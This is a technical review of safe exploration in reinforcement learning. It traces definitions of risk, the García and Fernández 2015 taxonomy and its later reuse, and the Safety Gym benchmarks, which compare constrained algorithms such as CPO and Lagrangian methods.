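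This counterexample is a serious problem for any scheme that labels only states, because risk accumulates over repeated visits while a state's label stays the same. The gas turbine labels avoid the problem only because they allow no risk at all, so none can accumulate. Under them, flying through the gap would count as fatal and be forbidden. A designer who accepts some risk has to rate policies instead, or include the number of earlier passages in the state, in which case the labels no longer describe places. The counterexample does not apply to measuring risk by the probability of ever entering an error state, since that probability is already a property of a policy.

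The definition of δ-safety fixes one homeward policy before averaging over the possible worlds, because the agent does not know which world it is in. A simpler definition would require only that a way home exist in each world the agent considers possible. In the counterexample, two worlds are equally likely, and the way back from state B leads through state U in one and through state L in the other. The trip to B would count as safe under the simpler definition because both worlds have a way home, but the agent would have to guess which one to take.

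The last idea is to plan with the **average dynamics**, a single transition table averaged over the possible worlds. Suppose a rover must climb a bank to get home, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it can climb the bank every time and a 20 per cent chance that it never can. In the averaged table, each attempt has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, so the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.97 per cent. In reality, if the first attempt fails, so will the others, and the chance of getting home is still 80 per cent. Moldovan and Abbeel object on these grounds to the turbine method, which relies on a best estimate of the dynamics and ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

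Their own algorithm does plan with averaged dynamics, but it subtracts a penalty for uncertain transitions:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min\big(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[P_{s,a,s'}]\big)\big]$$

They prove that the resulting figure never exceeds the true chance of getting home. The algorithm first finds the best homeward policy under this penalty, then the most informative outbound policy that still meets the limit δ. Both steps are efficient, but the method is somewhat too cautious. For the bank, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of getting home to 60 per cent. The estimate is also too low in one of their grid worlds, where a move is safe with probability 0.8 but the agent makes it only if δ is 0.6 or less.

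The main experiment simulated a rover exploring a two-kilometre by one-kilometre area of Mars, with heights taken from satellite data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the uncertainty of the rover's height map fell over 15,000 steps. Ordinary exploration scored 3,214 because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Safe exploration scored 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. A constraint based on plain averaged dynamics did as badly as no constraint, even at 0.98.

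In this setting, the safety limit made exploration more productive, so caution does not always reduce the information gathered. But the result depends on terrain with many traps and a prior map good enough to reveal them. Planning also took about 5 to 11 seconds per step, compared with 1.6 for ordinary exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later obtained similar guarantees with less computation for worlds without randomness, by treating the safety of a state separately from whether the agent can reach it and return.

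Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, call the definition too strict because it excludes tasks in which the robot cannot undo its actions or has no reason to return. A rover that ends its mission intact at a distant site would count as lost. For their tracked rescue robot, they judged whole runs in a deliberately cautious simulator. A run was unsafe if the robot tipped over, hit something hard or struck an object with a delicate part. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework can accommodate other limits, such as one on the chance of leaving a predefined region, but they did not test these.

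### Unfamiliar states as risky states

García and Fernández took a third approach with PI-SRL, a method they published in a journal in 2012 and describe in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the designer already has a controller that is safe but mediocre. The agent keeps a memory of *cases*, which are states it has met together with the actions it took there. A new state $s$ is *known* if it lies within a distance θ of some stored case and *unknown* otherwise. Risk is then simply:

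$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s, s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the $s_j$ are the stored states and $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance.

The agent begins by imitating the safe controller. On a simulated helicopter, an agent that simply recorded everything the controller did still crashed continuously after 100 flights and 600,000 stored cases. PI-SRL instead lets the agent act from memory in known states and gives control to the safe controller in unknown ones, storing new cases only in unknown states. Once the imitation works, the agent adds a little random noise to its actions in known states to look for improvements. If the noise leads to an unknown state, the safe controller takes over until the agent is back in a known one. The agent updates its memory only from runs that scored about as well as the best so far.

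The size of the noise, σ, sets how much risk the agent takes. In a business simulator where the agent ran a company against five hand-written competitors, low and medium noise caused no bankruptcies, but profits were weak. Noise ten times higher than medium gave the best results, with a few bankruptcies. Raising it tenfold again caused more bankruptcies and lowered profits. García and Fernández also ran a method that learns the probability of an error state, but the company went bankrupt too rarely for that method to learn what to avoid.

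PI-SRL needs neither a list of error states nor a reward that reflects danger. Its weak point is that it assumes every error state lies in unknown territory. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* concedes that if the edge of the known region is also the edge of the dangerous one, exploration will often lead the agent into an accident. Whether a state is labelled risky also depends more on the agent's memory than on the world, so the same hovering position can be risky in the first week and safe in the second, although the helicopter has not changed.

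### One mechanism, several vocabularies

The three methods are more similar than their definitions suggest. All three start the agent in a safe state, give it a test for danger, and include a second policy that can return it to safety. They also all rely on outside knowledge, which training without accidents requires.

The tests detect quite different things. Suppose a rover is sitting undamaged at the bottom of a crater it cannot climb out of. Under the turbine labels, its state is safe, provided that no future reward has to fall below the threshold. Under the return-home definition, the trip there was a failure. PI-SRL would rate the state by whether the rover had stored a similar one. Each verdict is reasonable, but nobody had yet written down which test suits a given task. The meaning of the terms also shifted between papers. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* still lists the turbine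 labels and the return-home rule as separate definitions of safety, but it says that people label the states, whereas Hans and colleagues based the labels on a reward threshold and the behaviour of the system.

García and Fernández made an early attempt to sort methods in the related-work section of their 2012 article. They divided the field into approaches based on the return and its variance, approaches based on error states, and approaches that use teachers. The first two classes group methods by how they define risk, but the third groups them by their source of knowledge, and they say the work in it never defines risk explicitly. Some methods therefore fall into two classes. García and Fernández put the turbine work under error states, although one of its two experiments learned the backup policy from a teacher. Their own method also uses a teacher, and it takes its formal notion of an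 error state from Geibel and Wysotzki. Three years later, they replaced this division with the tree in their survey.

In 2014, two of the researchers behind the rescue robot published an overview of safe exploration for robots. It covered techniques ranging from simple algorithms to methods based on previous experience or on predicting states. They also discussed how to define safety in real applications, and concluded that absolute safety apparently cannot be achieved in a continuous and random world. This conclusion counts against the turbine labels, at least if their guarantees are taken literally.

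None of these schemes became standard, probably largely because of their narrow scope. The turbine labels sort states, and δ-safety separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, but neither can classify an algorithm that subtracts variance from the return. The experiments also gave researchers little reason to switch schemes, since no two of the three approaches were tested on the same problem. Hans and colleagues compared their results with the best possible policy on their own simulator, Moldovan and Abbeel with exploration methods that had no safety limit or a naive one, and García and Fernández with an evolutionary method and one based on error states.

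## The García and Fernández taxonomy of 2015

The early schemes for safe exploration each covered one corner of the field. García and Fernández wanted a scheme for all of it. Their survey, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in August 2015, puts exponential utility, recorded helicopter flights and a joystick with a punishment button into a single tree. Below the main split, between methods that change the optimisation criterion and methods that change the exploration process, the tree has twelve leaves:

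- Optimisation criterion
  - Worst case: inherent uncertainty; parameter uncertainty
  - Risk-sensitive: exponential functions; weighted sum of return and risk
  - Constrained
  - Other criteria
- Exploration process
  - External knowledge
    - Initial knowledge
    - Demonstrations
    - Teacher advice: the learner asks; the teacher steps in; other arrangements
  - Risk-directed exploration

### Changing the objective

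Heger's worst-case algorithm belongs to the leaf for inherent uncertainty, which covers dangers that come from chance. So does a compromise that Gaskett proposed in 2003. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and it assumes that the agent will choose the best action next. Gaskett's version moves the estimate towards a mixture of the best and the worst next action:

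$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

When the mixing weight $\beta$ is 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and when it is 1, the agent expects to choose the worst action every time. In Gaskett's cliff task, an agent with a weight of 0.5 was already as pessimistic as Heger's, although it sometimes reached the goal and Heger's did not. The method fits its category in the taxonomy only loosely, because it takes the minimum over the agent's own actions rather than over chance outcomes.

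The leaf for parameter uncertainty contains robust methods. For example, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) plan backwards from the end of the task, assuming the worst transition probabilities at each step.

Borkar's variant of Q-learning (2002) is one of the few methods in the exponential functions category that need no model. The agent learns from experience to maximise exponential utility, provided the number of states is finite.

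The other risk-sensitive leaf is for methods that maximise expected return minus a multiple of some measure of risk. García and Fernández put Mihatsch and Neuneier's 2002 algorithm there. After each step, the algorithm compares what happened with what the agent had predicted, and it gives bad surprises more weight than good ones, which makes the agent's estimates pessimistic. This is hard to see as a weighted sum of return and risk, and Geibel and Wysotzki note that there is no explicit expression for how the algorithm's parameter affects the value function. García and Fernández themselves report that the algorithm behaves like exponential utility in the limit, which would be a good reason to move it to the exponential utility leaf.

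For the constrained criterion, Castro, Tamar and Mannor (2012) maximise expected return while keeping its variance below a limit. They replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it, then apply ordinary optimisation. The constraints in this class need not concern accidents. For example, Abe and colleagues (2010) built a system for New York State's tax department that learned to collect debts under legal, business and resource constraints.

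The leaf for other criteria draws mostly on finance. Morimura and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of returns so that users can apply various risk measures to it, but they had shown their algorithm to work only on a problem with 14 states. Castro and colleagues appear again because they also tried maximising the Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with its spread. In an investment problem where one asset might default, their agent almost never bought that asset, and they suggested that other measures might be more prudent.

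### Changing the exploration

Driessens and Džeroski (2004) provide an example of initial knowledge. They record a human's demonstrations, fit a function that estimates the value of some actions, and let the agent start exploring from those estimates. The agent spends less time on random actions, but it has no protection once it reaches a state the demonstrations did not cover.

In the category for demonstrations, recorded examples are used to build a model rather than to initialize the learner. Abbeel and Ng (2005) record a teacher performing the task, fit a model of the machine to all the recordings so far, find a good policy for that model, and test the policy on the real machine. The learning itself happens offline, so it harms nothing. García and Fernández object that the quality of the demonstrations limits the result, though they also say these learners outperform their teachers.

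Teacher advice continues during training. In Clouse's method (1997), the learner asks for help when its estimates for the best and worst available actions are nearly equal, a sign of uncertainty. This works badly in a maze, where one step in any direction makes little difference to the return, so even a well-trained agent appears uncertain. García and Fernández's own PI-SRL, which calls on a safe controller in unfamiliar states, is in the same leaf of the taxonomy. In a 2013 successor, PR-SRL, the probability of following the teacher rises gradually as the agent approaches unfamiliar states.

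In the method of Vidal and colleagues (2013), a human teacher watches a robot and decides when to step in. The teacher presses a button to punish a mistake, and the robot learns from the punishment and hands over control. The teacher then uses a joystick to drive the robot to a better position and presses a second button to resume training. García and Fernández find this kind of supervision unreliable, because the same person may intervene in one situation but not in a very similar one.

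Rosenstein and Barto (2004) let neither side decide alone. Their agent carries out a blend of two actions:

$$a = k\,a_E + (1-k)\,a_T$$

where $a_E$ is the learner's exploratory action, $a_T$ is the teacher's, and $k$ runs from 0 to 1. The learner can raise $k$ when it is confident, and the teacher can set it to 0 on losing confidence in the learner. Such averages make sense for a control stick. A choice between "left" and "right" would need a different way to combine them.

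Risk-directed exploration needs no teacher. Gehring and Precup (2013) measure how *controllable* each action is, using the size of the agent's prediction errors $\delta$:

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big)$$

With repeated updates, $C$ settles near minus the average size of the error. The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q + wC$, where $w$ sets the weight given to predictability. Suppose one action has an estimated return of 10 and a typical error of 2, while another has 9.5 and 0.5. With $w = 0.5$ they score 9 and 9.25, so the agent takes the more predictable one. The penalty $wC$ does not distort the estimates $Q$, and the agent can stop applying it later. Gehring and Precup applied the method successfully to a simulated helicopter.

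### The table beneath the tree

García and Fernández added a second layer to the tree, a table that describes 30 entries, each a paper or a group of related papers, along four dimensions. They are the type of learner, the size of the state and action spaces, the form of risk, and the exploration strategy. Most learners were *model-free*, which means that they learn from rewards without estimating how the environment works. Counting the entries by class gives the following picture:

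| Class | Entries | Model-free | Large or continuous action space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Risk-sensitive | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Constrained | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Initial knowledge | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Teacher advice | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Risk-directed exploration | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 21 | 9 |

García and Fernández thought the shortage of model-based methods was a missed opportunity, since an agent with a model can predict the consequences of an action before taking it. They recognized that researchers had avoided these methods because an agent has to explore widely to build an accurate model. This exploration is dangerous, and the amount needed grows quickly with the number of variables. Abbeel addressed this by learning the model from a teacher's demonstrations.

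Only nine entries dealt with large action spaces, such as the continuous controls of a helicopter. Eight of these were among the 18 entries that used external knowledge. The ninth, the variance-limited method of Castro and colleagues, was among the 12 that did not. García and Fernández do not remark on this pattern, but a useful taxonomy ought to bring out such patterns. It may not reflect the methods' limits, because the table records the problems on which researchers had tried each method, not the largest it could handle. People who write about worst-case criteria may prefer small examples.

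The exploration column shows that six of the ten entries that change the objective explore greedily, always taking the action that currently looks best. This fits the branch's focus, which is mainly on the final policy. In the constrained class, the limits also apply during training, so the choice of exploration method matters less because the agent explores only among policies it considers safe.

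The risk column works less well because its values describe different kinds of things, so a reader can't use it to compare two methods. Some values, such as variance or error states, define danger. "Human" means that a person decides what counts as risky. "Accurate model", the value for the demonstration methods, is something the designer needs.

### Looking for gaps

García and Fernández also used the scheme to suggest new research. They asked whether a method maximises a risk-adjusted objective or the ordinary return, and whether it detects immediate danger, long-term danger or both. This gave them five situations:

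| What the agent maximises | Danger it detects separately | Methods in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted objective | None | Most methods that change the criterion |
| Risk-adjusted objective | Immediate | Open for future research |
| Ordinary return | Immediate | Teacher advice |
| Ordinary return | Long-term | Risk-directed exploration |
| Ordinary return | Immediate and long-term | Still an open issue |

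The argument for the two open combinations is that the known ways of detecting danger fail at different times. An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states has some protection from the first flight onward, but by the time a state looks unfamiliar, it may be too late to save the helicopter. An agent that estimates the probability of a crash can detect danger many steps ahead, but only after it has learned to make that estimate.

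For the risk-adjusted case, García and Fernández propose combining Geibel and Wysotzki's objective with requests for help in unfamiliar states. For the ordinary return, they suggest that the agent call its teacher when the state is unfamiliar or the estimated risk passes a threshold.

García and Fernández also propose taking Geibel and Wysotzki's risk estimate out of the objective, using it only to guide exploration, and comparing the results. This would test whether the main split in the tree makes a practical difference, because both versions would use the same measure of risk. Later researchers did build methods with a separate risk estimate. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes one that trains a "safety critic" in advance to recognise unsafe conditions and choose safe actions. This method comes close to what García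 and Fernández suggested, but it is not the comparison they proposed.

Not every method fits the five situations. An agent that starts from a teacher's examples, or learns from a model built on them, maximises the ordinary return and does not need to detect anything. García and Fernández associate the whole exploration branch with detecting immediate danger, but that description fits teacher advice, not these two methods.

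### Where the boundaries give way

García and Fernández admit several problems with the tree's boundaries. They say that the exploration branch includes the criterion branch, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. Their remedy is in effect to put any method that builds risk into the objective in the criterion branch, even if its exploration also changes. Only methods that leave the objective alone go in the exploration branch. This rule is reasonable, and it would make the branches exclusive if everyone agreed on what counts as changing the objective.

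García and Fernández concede that the constrained criterion could sit in the exploration branch, because an agent that maximises expected return subject to a limit on crashes is still maximising expected return. They keep it under the optimisation criterion because they regard adding constraints as enough of a transformation of that criterion, which is more a decision than an argument. As a result, Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a rover always be able to return home is oddly placed under the optimisation criterion, although it was designed purely to make exploration safe.

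García and Fernández argue the case of risk-directed exploration better. They accept that the method would move to the constrained class if Gehring and Precup's controllability became a constraint, but reply that it would then be a different algorithm with different results. A constrained agent must satisfy its limits, at least with a stated probability, whereas a bonus for controllability only makes some actions more attractive, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. This distinction between a requirement and a preference is clear and matters to an engineer, and it would probably have made a better main division than the one they chose.

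García and Fernández also list the same advantage and drawback for risk-directed exploration as for the risk-sensitive criterion: both detect long-term risk, but neither can detect risky situations from the early steps of learning. Teacher advice, which is in the same branch as risk-directed exploration, has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A method's ability to protect the agent early therefore depends more on whether it uses outside knowledge than on which branch it belongs to.

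García and Fernández classify Geibel and Wysotzki's method as risk-sensitive because its algorithm uses a weighted sum of return and risk, although the problem it solves is a constrained one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* repeats their four criteria but gives the same method as the example of the constrained criterion. Both placements are defensible, since the taxonomy has no rule on whether to classify a method by its problem formulation or by its algorithm. But a repeatable taxonomy should prevent careful readers from putting the same paper in different classes.

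The double entry for Castro and colleagues is a less serious problem. It arises because their paper tested two criteria and the tree classifies papers. Classifying each algorithm separately would remove it.

García and Fernández also use the exploration branch for methods that researchers had tested in risky domains and that reduced accidents there, even if the methods were not designed for safety. The branch can therefore include a technique for learning from demonstrations that was tested on a helicopter but exclude a similar one that was tested only on a board game.

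The survey's contradictory signs for the risk parameter $\beta$ are related to the taxonomy's tree structure. The general definition of $\beta$ covers the whole risk-sensitive class, but its sign is correct only for the weighted-sum leaf, where the formula subtracts $\beta$ times the risk. In the exponential leaf, the expansion adds half of $\beta$ times the variance, so the sign is reversed. García and Fernández don't explain the discrepancy, but most likely they took the formulas from literatures with opposite conventions and wrote one definition for both.

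### What later authors did with it

The main division is still used, at least to introduce the subject. Ten years later, *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* presents the two branches as the field's two main approaches. It classifies shielding, in which a separate component replaces unsafe actions, among the methods that change exploration. This makes sense during training, but a shield can stay in place after deployment, when the agent has stopped exploring.

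Other papers kept the two-way split but changed the labels. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) calls the branches "reward shaping" and "safe exploration", describes these as more general terms, and adds adversarial training as an emerging third category. "Reward shaping" is hardly more general, because the branch includes constrained problems, and constraints are usually used to keep safety out of the reward. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses almost the same definition of safety as the 2015 survey but considers only learning with constraints and safe exploration through outside information, so the worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria have no category of their own.

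Surveys devoted to safety narrowed the scheme further. Wachi and colleagues call the 2015 survey "eminent" and repeat its four optimisation criteria, but cover only the constrained one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* mentions both branches of the taxonomy, but also covers only the constrained criterion. Wachi and colleagues leave Moldovan and Abbeel's return-home rule outside their main framework, while Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, keep it as one of the central kinds of safety requirement.

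Kim and colleagues also covered optimisation problems with no sequence of states, such as choosing settings for an expensive laboratory experiment, where one bad choice may break the equipment. They therefore needed other dimensions, and their tables record whether an algorithm aims to optimise or to learn, whether it needs a starting point known to be safe, and how it predicts the safety of an untried point. Their definition of the problem also sets a limit on the number of failures, which may be zero. Six years after García and Fernández's taxonomy, Kim and colleagues described these tables as "a first attempt of a classification" of the algorithms they reviewed.

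*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* calls the 2015 work the earliest survey in the field, but classifies methods differently, by the mathematical certificate each uses to show that a system is safe or stable. According to the review, the 2015 survey does not cover such certificates. Many of the methods in the newer review did not exist when García and Fernández wrote.

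Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) propose the most thorough replacement in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the optimisation criterion, the method for achieving it and the exploration strategy as three components of training a policy, so the branches of the 2015 taxonomy are no longer alternatives. Additional knowledge and human involvement have separate sections, so a method that combines a constraint with a human adviser can appear under several headings. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez keep García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning but also require that the reward match the task's true objective and that people be able to intervene. The 2015 taxonomy partly covers human intervention through teacher advice, but it has no category for a reward that is wrong to begin with, as in the tank problem.

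## Safety Gym and constraints as the common standard

After 2015, surveys narrowed García and Fernández's taxonomy until little remained except the constrained criterion. Part of the reason is probably Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with a fixed scoring method that OpenAI released in November 2019. Such a benchmark can partly substitute for a taxonomy, because the researchers who use it all start from the same question.

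### Six approaches in 2016

Three years earlier, constraints had no special status. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an overview of research problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, refers readers to the 2015 survey for a thorough review and then lists six general approaches to safe exploration:

| Approach in 2016 | What it involves | Nearest class in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive criteria | Optimise the worst case, keep very bad results improbable, or penalise variance | Worst case, risk-sensitive, partly constrained |
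| Demonstrations | Start from an expert's behaviour and stay close to it | Initial knowledge, demonstrations |
| Simulated exploration | Learn about danger in a simulator, then act cautiously in reality | None |
| Bounded exploration | Explore freely where even the worst action does limited harm | Constrained |
| Trusted policy oversight | Try only actions from which a trusted policy could recover | Teacher advice |
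| Human oversight | Ask a person about actions that might be unsafe | Teacher advice |

Amodei and colleagues group in one entry methods that García and Fernández divide among three classes, and they list simulation separately. They also classify the rule that a rover must be able to return home as a way of exploring, not as a change of objective. But their list has no rules for deciding which entry a method belongs to. For example, the gas turbine method fits both bounded exploration and trusted policy oversight, because it keeps the agent among safe states and also relies on a backup policy.

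Constraints appear only in the discussion of bounded exploration, in a remark about methods that keep a separate safety function within limits with high probability. Amodei and colleagues also asked for a broad suite of test environments with "conceptually distinct pitfalls", covering both physical and abstract catastrophes. They worried that agents trained on a few idiosyncratic dangers would learn to avoid only those.

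### Two ways to enforce a limit

The first experiments on Safety Gym compared two ways of training a neural network under a cost limit. *Lagrangian methods* learn a price for cost, written λ, and solve:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, $J_r$ for the expected return, $J_c$ for the expected total cost and $d$ for the limit. While the agent adjusts its weights to raise the whole expression, the price follows the cost:

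$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

With a cost limit of 25 and a step size α of 0.01, an average cost of 60 raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.35. If the cost then drops to 20, each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.05, so undoing the rise takes seven updates, during which the agent is more cautious than necessary. The same lag means the agent is not cautious enough when costs suddenly rise.

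Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm, CPO, that calculates the price from scratch at every update. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the next one by solving:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

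The *advantage* $A$ measures how much more return an action brings than the current policy's average action, and $A_c$ does the same for cost. The middle condition predicts the new policy's cost from data gathered under the old one. That prediction is reliable only when the two policies are similar, so the last condition limits how much the policy can change in one update.

Achiam and colleagues proved that, if the agent solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

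$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any single state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so the bound allows large violations unless ε is tiny. Real networks are also too big for an exact solution, and CPO approximates it. If an update still leads to a policy that breaks the limit, the algorithm tries to recover by temporarily ignoring the return and only lowering the cost.

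In the CPO experiments, simulated robots had to run in circles without leaving a narrow safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot the limit. A four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the method raised the penalty.

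### The argument for a single formalism

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper in which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, begins with a complaint much like García and Fernández's. Different papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to compare methods or to see which lines of research were most promising. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for safe exploration. They recommended that researchers specify safety separately from the task and write it as a constraint, but they did not recommend a particular algorithm.

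The Safety Gym paper's main argument for constraints comes from engineering practice, where making a system safe largely means keeping it away from hazards. A designer who instead puts safety into the reward has to choose a penalty for unsafe behavior, and cannot check before training whether it will produce the desired level of safety. The CPO experiments had shown how sensitive the results are to this choice. On one task, an agent trained with a penalty weight of 1 violated the safety constraint heavily, while one trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. Even a well-chosen penalty may fail to keep the agent safe during training.

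Critics had objected that people can specify a cost as badly as a reward, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. They also conjectured, but did not test in their experiments, that costs would transfer between tasks better than rewards, since a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building.

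"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" rejects the main alternatives to constraints. Risk measures based on the return mix up the task with safety, which was the problem with the tank that could overflow without lowering the reward. The paper rejects the return-home rule as too strict, as Pecka and colleagues had. Optimising several objectives at once comes closer to what the paper is looking for, but it lacks a threshold beyond which extra safety no longer matters.

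The case for separating safety from reward is strong, but it supports constraints in general rather than a limit on expected total cost specifically. Ray and colleagues mention that the same framework allows limits on the probability of a high cost, on CVaR and on the cost in each state. Safety Gym's software reports the cost at every step and lets the user choose the form of the limit. Ray and colleagues' evaluation protocol used only expected total cost, and later benchmarks copied that protocol.

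### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car steers with two independently driven wheels. Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. A robot must reach a series of goal positions, press a series of highlighted buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Its simulated sensors include a form of lidar that detects nearby objects.

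The five kinds of unsafe element are danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task comes at three levels of difficulty. The nine environments at level 0 contain no dangers and are for debugging. The other 18 are for testing, with more dangers at level 2 than at level 1. The layout changes at the start of every episode so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

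The cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. As with error states, this treats all accidents as equal, so a step in a danger zone counts as much as a collision with a gremlin. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25. An agent could therefore pass with unsafe interactions in 2.5 per cent of its steps, or with 50 unsafe steps in half its episodes and none in the rest.

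### Three measures and a ranking rule

Ray and colleagues measured the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They used the cost rate to score safety during learning. A cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average training episode met the limit.

They called this choice "potentially controversial". One could instead count only the cost above the limit, but they argued that every unsafe event carries roughly the same risk, whether or not the agent is still within that limit. They also conceded that a run that swings between safe and dangerous behaviour can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can average away its early accidents.

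"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" ranks every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet the limit, one beats another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. Two such agents are left unranked if one has a higher return and the other had fewer accidents in training, which is reasonable.

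The baselines were PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignored cost in these tests. To average over environments, Ray and colleagues divided each score by that of PPO. "Violation" in the table is the cost above the limit, again relative to PPO:

| Algorithm | Final return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
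| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97 to 98 per cent of PPO's excess cost, while CPO removed only about 41 per cent. This contradicted the 2017 result. CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but that did not improve its rank under the ranking rule. The two Lagrangian methods remain unranked relative to each other because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

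Ray and colleagues blamed the result on CPO's approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that the earlier team used in most of its experiments, although CPO had nearly met its limits without it in 2017. The new comparison used three runs per environment and hand-tuned settings. Still, Achiam was an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

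None of the constrained algorithms worked on the Doggo robot. PPO-Lagrangian kept its excess cost to 2 per cent of PPO's but had a return of 0.0, while unconstrained PPO learned to walk and complete tasks. A robot that achieves nothing can therefore rank above one that completes tasks but exceeds its cost limit.

The results soon led to a better Lagrangian method. The usual Lagrange multiplier reacts only to accumulated violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) made it also respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, as many industrial controllers do. This damped the swings in cost and gave the best result on Safety Gym at the time.

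### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym depended on a software interface that lost support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it on current software as *Safety-Gymnasium* and added more robots, speed limits, camera input and tasks for several agents. The formulation stayed the same, including the limit of 25. They also published 16 algorithms in a common library.

Their results change the picture of 2019. The following table counts the tasks in which the final policy stayed within its limit:

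| Algorithm | Navigation (20 tasks) | Speed limits (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 |

CPO no longer looks much worse than Lagrangian methods as a class. It ties with one of the two Lagrangian methods on navigation and beats both on speed limits. Results also depend on the implementation. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on a humanoid robot with a speed limit. All three met the limit, but their returns were 0.71, 0.36 and 0.05 times PPO's.

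The experiments of 2017, 2019 and 2023 all set a limit on expected total cost, so they belong to a single class, yet their results for CPO conflict. A shared formulation makes such conflicts visible, but differences in environments, tuning and code can still reverse the ranking of algorithms.

Papers that use the same benchmark may still test agents on different tasks. *SafeDreamer* (2023), for example, tests an agent that plans with a learned model on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but with rearranged cameras and a modified state description. All the agents in those experiments had the same settings, but their scores are not strictly comparable with those in other papers.

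The code OpenAI released alongside Safety Gym contained only a handful of algorithms and relied on outdated software. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with code for dozens of algorithms, and its catalogue is in effect another taxonomy. The top level sorts methods mainly by where their data come from: the current policy, older experience, a learned model or a fixed dataset. The next level sorts them mostly by technique, such as Lagrange multipliers (learned weights on constraint violations) or penalty functions.

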